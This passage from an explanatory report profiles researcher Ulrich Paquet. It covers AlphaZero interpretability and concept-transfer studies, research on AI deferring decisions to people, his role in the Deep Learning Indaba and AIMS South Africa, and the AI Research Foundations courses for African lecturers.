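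McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation. One reason is that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Suppose a network represents whether the queens are still on the board but nothing else about attacks. Kings are in more danger when there are queens, so a probe would predict king safety better than chance even though the network does not represent it.

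A network can also hold information that it does not use. A likely example in AlphaZero is "imbalance", Stockfish's measure of how well each side's mix of pieces works together. Probes could detect it in early blocks but not in the last one. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from six of Stockfish's concepts, imbalance ended up with almost no weight. Proving that a network uses a concept would require changing the concept while keeping the rest of the position the same, which is difficult in chess.

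The probes revealed little about the later blocks, where most of the patterns remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues write that their results are far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero, but that closer examination could show more. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. AlphaZero had shown a similar drift as it grew stronger, when Stockfish's measures of material and threats became harder to read from its network.

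### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has learned concepts that humans don't have, people might be able to learn them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such concepts and teach them to grandmasters. Lisa Schut, of the University of Oxford, did the work at Google DeepMind, and Paquet and Kim were co-authors. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), appeared in March 2025.

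They represented a concept as a list of weights for the activations in one layer. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a weaker line its search had rejected. They looked for weights that scored the chosen line higher at every move, while keeping as many weights as possible at zero. For example, if each position had only two activations, these might be (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the chosen line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 3) along the rejected line. Weights of (1, 0) score the chosen line 3 and 4 and the rejected one 1 and 2, so the first activation is enough to tell them apart. In practice, they compared the chosen line with several rejected ones to reduce the risk of finding a meaningless pattern. They also reversed the comparison to find plans that avoid something.

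Most of the concepts found in this way were familiar or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

1. They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. They tested whether each concept could help an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating it. This student trained on some of the positions and took a test on others. The step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
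3. They tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both the second and third steps. The student programs learned more from positions illustrating a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

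Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions before solving new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
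|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

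Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The usual calculation over 13 concepts with these rises and falls gives a standard error of at least 0.32, so the average gain is less certain than they report.

The larger problem is that no grandmasters took the second test without studying the solutions, or after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but think the second is less likely with players this experienced. The experiment with student programs did include a comparison with random positions, so it gives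 stronger evidence than the grandmasters' results that the concept itself was learned.

Four exceptional players agreed with AlphaZero more often after seeing its solutions, but the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the chosen concepts, whether it lasted, or whether weaker players could learn the same ideas. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and suggest that the method could be used to find concepts in other AI systems, though they did not try this.

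### When an AI hands a decision to a person

Paquet also worked on subjects other than chess while at DeepMind. His home page lists a report on data readiness for DELVE, the Royal Society's initiative on data and epidemics. He also co-wrote *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), on systems that make a prediction when they are likely to be right and otherwise leave the decision to a person.

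Designers of such systems usually assumed that people would decide these cases as they would on their own. The 2021 study tested this with data from wildlife conservation, by varying what people knew about the AI's decision to hand over a case. People were significantly more accurate when they knew the AI had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. The study concluded that designers need to consider how a system notifies people of a handover, and to measure the combined accuracy of the person and the AI.

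A later experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025), reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that hiding inaccurate AI predictions partly protected clinicians from being misled. But when clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, they missed more conditions that needed treatment, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before.

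## Teaching and institution building in Africa

Paquet began his work in Africa with Shakir Mohamed, another South African researcher at DeepMind. Paquet submitted his doctoral thesis at Cambridge in 2007, the year Mohamed started a doctorate in machine learning there, according to TIME's *Shakir Mohamed*. They became close friends and were often among the only Africans at international AI conferences, iAfrica reports. In 2017 they founded the Deep Learning Indaba with Vukosi Marivate, later chair of data science at the University of Pretoria, and others. An indaba is a gathering to discuss a serious topic.

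In *An Indaba to Advance Data Talent*, Marivate says the problem began with big technology companies, which typically had sales offices in Africa but did little research or engineering there. In *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa*, Google's Eusebe and Yeh (2026) put the continent's share of contributions to AI research at 1.8%, although about a fifth of the world's people live there.

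### The yearly meeting and IndabaX

The first Indaba took place in 2017 at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Over 300 people from 23 African countries attended, and 650 people attended the next year at Stellenbosch University, according to an encyclopedia article, *Deep Learning Indaba*. Fourie-Basson (2018), in *Africa needs fundamental research in machine learning*, reported that Mohamed said at Stellenbosch that the organisers wanted to strengthen local universities so that students would not have to leave Africa to learn from the best.

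In August 2025, 988 people from 47 African countries and about a dozen others attended the Deep Learning Indaba in Kigali, Rwanda, and more than 200 joined online, according to its *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026). The most recent meeting was at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos, Nigeria, from 2 to 7 August 2026, but the latest attendance figures are still those from Kigali.

Many more people apply than there are places, with 2,974 applicants in 2025. Deep Learning Indaba's *Participate in The Indaba* describes two ways to attend in person. People who can pay enter a ticket lottery, and others apply for financial aid, which always covers the registration fee and sometimes travel and accommodation. On the aid form, applicants explain what they would take back to their local community. In 2025 the organisers awarded 390 travel grants.

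The week combines coding tutorials, talks, research posters and workshops. Anyone can propose a workshop, and the organisers chose 12 of the 42 proposals in 2025. Experienced researchers also mentor students, during the week and through a year-round scheme that had 135 pairs in 2025. Some mentors help authors prepare papers. The 2025 meeting produced the Indaba's first full peer-reviewed proceedings, with 19 of about 95 papers accepted.

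IndabaX uses the same model in individual countries. Local teams submit plans for their event's content, outreach, budget and inclusion, and the Indaba gives each team it selects an average of $2,000. TIME counted IndabaX events in 36 countries in 2023. In 2025 the Indaba selected teams in 47 countries. Three events fell through for organisational or financial reasons, and about 6,000 people attended the other 44. The grants for those events therefore came to roughly $88,000, or $15 per person, although local teams may also have raised money elsewhere.

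The Indaba's effect on African research is harder to judge. Several research communities grew out of its workshops, including Masakhane, which works on African languages. People who met at past Indabas later founded companies such as Lelapa AI. Attendees surveyed in 2025 gave the meeting 4.5 out of 5 for helping shape their ideas about future study or careers. But they had chosen to come, and some might have had similar careers anyway. Deep Learning Indaba acknowledges that it had not systematically measured long-term outcomes, and now plans to survey alumni after six and twelve months. Also following people who lost the ticket lottery would give a fairer comparison, though it would leave out everyone who applied for financial aid.

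Deep Learning Indaba's *2026 Organisers* lists Paquet as one of five trustees, with Mohamed as chair. Three general chairs and volunteer committees organise the yearly meeting. Paquet's biography in *AI and Chess* (2023), a notice from NITheCS, a South African institute for theoretical and computational sciences, describes him as a co-founder and co-director of the Indaba who does this work in his spare time. He also speaks at Indaba events, including one in Tunisia where he discussed machine learning and chess.

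### Stellenbosch and AIMS South Africa

Paquet has also been an extraordinary professor of applied mathematics at Stellenbosch University. South African universities give this title to experts whose main post is elsewhere. He wrote on his home page that he was helping to set up a one-year master's degree there in machine learning and artificial intelligence, starting in January 2022.

His next post was at the South African centre of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), in Muizenberg, Cape Town. The centre opened in 2003 as the first in the AIMS network, which later added centres in Senegal, Ghana, Cameroon and Rwanda. Paquet led only the South African centre, although MyBroadband describes him as executive director of AIMS.

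His appointment was part of an agreement with his employer, DeepMind. In early 2023 the company promised up to $4.5 million over four years for AI for Science, a new master's programme at AIMS South Africa. TechEconomy reported that Paquet would become the centre's executive director, lead the programme until 2027 and keep his DeepMind post. The money was to pay for full scholarships, equipment and computing for up to 160 students, or about $28,000 each. DeepMind staff would also mentor the students. The programme initially focused on cosmology, epidemiology and ecology, fields in which South Africa already had strong research groups.

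In his foreword to AIMS South Africa's *Annual Report 2023*, Paquet wrote that the programme would take up to 40 students a year and help increase the centre's master's places by 60%, to 90. The centre extended its lecture halls and renovated a house for about twenty students. It also built an online test of mathematics, problem solving and coding so that staff could assess all applicants to the programme in the same way. Visa delays prevented some students from other African countries from coming.

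The September 2023 intake had 16 AI for Science students, according to a newsletter from AIMS South Africa (2023). Paquet taught them a course called Applied Machine Learning at Scale.

Paquet stopped being director of AIMS South Africa at the end of November 2025. Karin-Therese Howell, a mathematician who had been the centre's academic director, took over on 1 December. NITheCS's *Prof Karin-Therese Howell appointed Director of AIMS-SA* confirms that Paquet was stepping down and that she succeeded him. In a January 2026 announcement, AIMS South Africa (2026) called him Director of AI, a different job at the same centre. Some pages, including AIMS South Africa's own profile of him, still give his old title.

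### AI Research Foundations

Paquet's main project in his new role is AI Research Foundations, a free set of eight online courses on how language models work. Google DeepMind developed the courses with academics at University College London (UCL), and learners and experts from AIMS helped adapt them to African settings. The sources for this credit organisations rather than individuals, so it is unclear how much of the material Paquet wrote himself. He is the project lead for the team at AIMS South Africa that trains university lecturers to teach the courses.

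Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, pays for the lecturer training. It gave $4 million to the FATE Foundation, a Nigerian non-profit that manages the programme with AIMS South Africa and makes grants to the participating universities. UCL supplies a teaching toolkit.

The courses take at least 58 hours in total and come with more than 40 notebooks of code and exercises. Learners need some Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability. AIMS South Africa's *An AI curriculum, taught by Africa's own lecturers* sets out the order.

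| Course | Hours | What learners do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build Your Own Small Language Model | 6 | Train a small model to predict the next piece of text |
| 2. Represent Your Language Data | 4 | Split text into units and turn them into numbers |
| 3. Design and Train Neural Networks | 4 | Build networks and test them on new data |
| 4. Discover the Transformer Architecture | 4 | Program the attention mechanism that most language models use |
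| 5. Fine-tune Your Model | 8 | Adapt a trained model to a particular task |
| 6. Align Your Model | 5 | Train a model on human preferences |
| 7. Accelerate Your Model | 7 | Reduce the memory and computing a model needs |
| 8. Capstone Project | 20+ | Build and deploy a model for a real problem |

The first course begins with n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting which words followed the previous few in the training text. If "good" follows "very" in 30 of 100 cases, the model gives it a probability of 30%. Most longer sequences never appear in the training text, so there is nothing to count. Learners then train a transformer, a neural network that handles long passages better.

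The second course covers byte-pair encoding, which starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair. In the text "banana band", the pair "an" occurs three times, so the program joins it first. Next, "b" and "an" occur together twice, so the program joins them into "ban". "Banana" is now three units, "ban", "an" and "a", instead of six letters. A model that learned its units mostly from English will usually break words in other languages into more pieces, so processing those languages takes more computation. In a paper that Deep Learning Indaba highlights, Hussen and colleagues found that current models support only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, and named biased splitting of text as one of the causes.

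In course four, learners program attention, which calculates how much each earlier unit of text matters to the current one. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number.

Courses five and seven teach ways to work with limited hardware. Low-rank adaptation, for example, keeps a trained model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the correction can be the product of a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table, which means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. A model with a billion weights takes about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 0.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy.

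In course six, learners use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a second model that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The courses also cover privacy and consent in data collection, and AI's use of energy, water and minerals. For the final project, learners build a dialogue system, a text classifier or a summariser.

### Training the lecturers

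The programme aims to reach 30 universities by 2028, with ten each in Nigeria and South Africa, six in Kenya and four in Ghana. It plans to train 292 lecturers and teaching assistants, who would then teach more than 30,900 students, or about 106 for each person trained. The cost is around $130 per student, far less than for the AI for Science master's, because the programme adds a course to an existing degree while the master's pays for a full year of study.

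Each university nominates its own lecturers and assistants. Before their workshop, they complete the first four courses and a practical test, and attend at least half of the live online sessions. They then spend five days together. AIMS South Africa's *AIMS Pilot Workshop* describes two exercises in which they practise teaching. In "Explain It Back" they explain a concept to other participants, in "Lecture It Back" they give a longer part of a lecture, and both exercises end with feedback. They also replace examples and datasets with ones that suit their own students.

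AIMS South Africa tested the format in Muizenberg in June 2026. Two workshops in Lagos and one in Accra followed in August. The lecturers were due to start teaching the courses in late 2026 and to supervise student projects into 2027. Each university must then report on how the teaching went.

So far the published evidence consists of enrolment figures and praise. Eusebe and Yeh wrote in March 2026 that the online courses had thousands of users worldwide. A separate free online group for learners across Africa has more than 600 members, according to AIMS South Africa's *AI Research Foundations*. The Data Science Africa network is bringing the curriculum to 15 universities in 11 countries. None of these figures shows how many people finished the courses or what they learned.

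The 36 testimonials in AIMS South Africa's *In their own words* are almost all enthusiastic, as expected since the organisers published them, but some give useful detail. One lecturer, who had earned a PhD before the AI boom, felt much closer to "the classroom of today", and another participant was already using "Explain It Back" in class. Several participants from medicine or neuroscience, who had little background in computing, found the material manageable with help, but a week's training may not be enough for them to teach transformers on their own. Testing lecturers and their students before and after the courses would help show whether it is.

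### Public views

Paquet's public statements are mostly about education. When the lecturer programme launched, he said it aimed to strengthen AI teaching and research in Africa, and that Google DeepMind had designed the curriculum "to broaden participation in AI research". He also discussed the programme on a podcast, *Google DeepMind on Equipping African AI Researchers of the Future*, whose description presents the courses as a way to close a technical skills gap at African universities. The Indaba, the master's degrees and the lecturer training likewise all put skills first, on the view that people who understand the technology can decide what to build with it.

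In another interview, recorded at the 2023 Indaba in Accra, he talked about South Africa's "AI winter", when the field was dormant there, and the field's later revival. iAfrikan's *Ulrich Paquet On AI Winter To A Bright African Future* (2024) summarises the conversation but gives no dates or causes for the winter.

He also sees AI as a tool for science. At the launch of AI for Science, he pointed to African work in epidemiology and cosmology and said he hoped local students would contribute to future discoveries. He and Mohamed set up the Indaba so that, in words quoted by MyBroadband, "Africans are owners and shapers of future advances in AI". No public statement by Paquet on AI safety, risk or governance was found.

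### Company money and African independence

Foreign technology companies have paid for much of this work. DeepMind sponsored the first Indaba. Two years later, in the OneZero article *Africa Is Building an A.I. Industry That Doesn't Look Like Silicon Valley*, Gershgorn (2019) reported that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies had provided about $300,000 in support. Gershgorn counted 11 American companies among the Indaba's 34 sponsors. Google Research and Google DeepMind also sponsored the 2026 meeting.

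Such support could leave African researchers dependent on the companies that provide it. In UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024), Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese member of a UN advisory body on AI, warned of a new "colonization" if foreign companies keep using African data without involving local people. Researchers can also depend on companies for computing power. Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM, its language model for five African languages, on eight processors that Microsoft provided for free. Lelapa owns the model, but Microsoft could have withdrawn the processors, so *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) rates the project's independence as only partial.

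AI Research Foundations has some of the same weaknesses. Learners access the courses through a Google website and use software that Google developed, and the programme's funding is time-limited. But the course materials have open licences, so a university can keep, change and teach them even if Google loses interest. Lecturers will also keep what they learned. Training therefore reduces the need for outside experts, but graduates who want to build large models will still need someone to provide computers.

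The Indaba's organisers say they can accept company money and still set their own direction. Marivate told Gershgorn that they needed to find a way to "build African machine learning in our image". The theme of the 2026 meeting was "Sovereign Intelligence", which the Indaba defines as Africa's ability to build, steward and understand its own systems, data and scientific direction. One workshop there was about building AI agents without depending on the leading companies' models. Google Research lists it among the sessions involving its own researchers. This shows that the Indaba can discuss this dependence openly with a sponsor taking part, but also how closely the Indaba and Google are connected.

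Paquet works for Google DeepMind, which developed the curriculum, paid for the AI for Science master's and sponsors the Indaba. He has also led AIMS South Africa and helps to govern the Indaba, both of which have accepted the company's support. There is no evidence that he has put his employer's interests first, but his praise for these partnerships is not independent.
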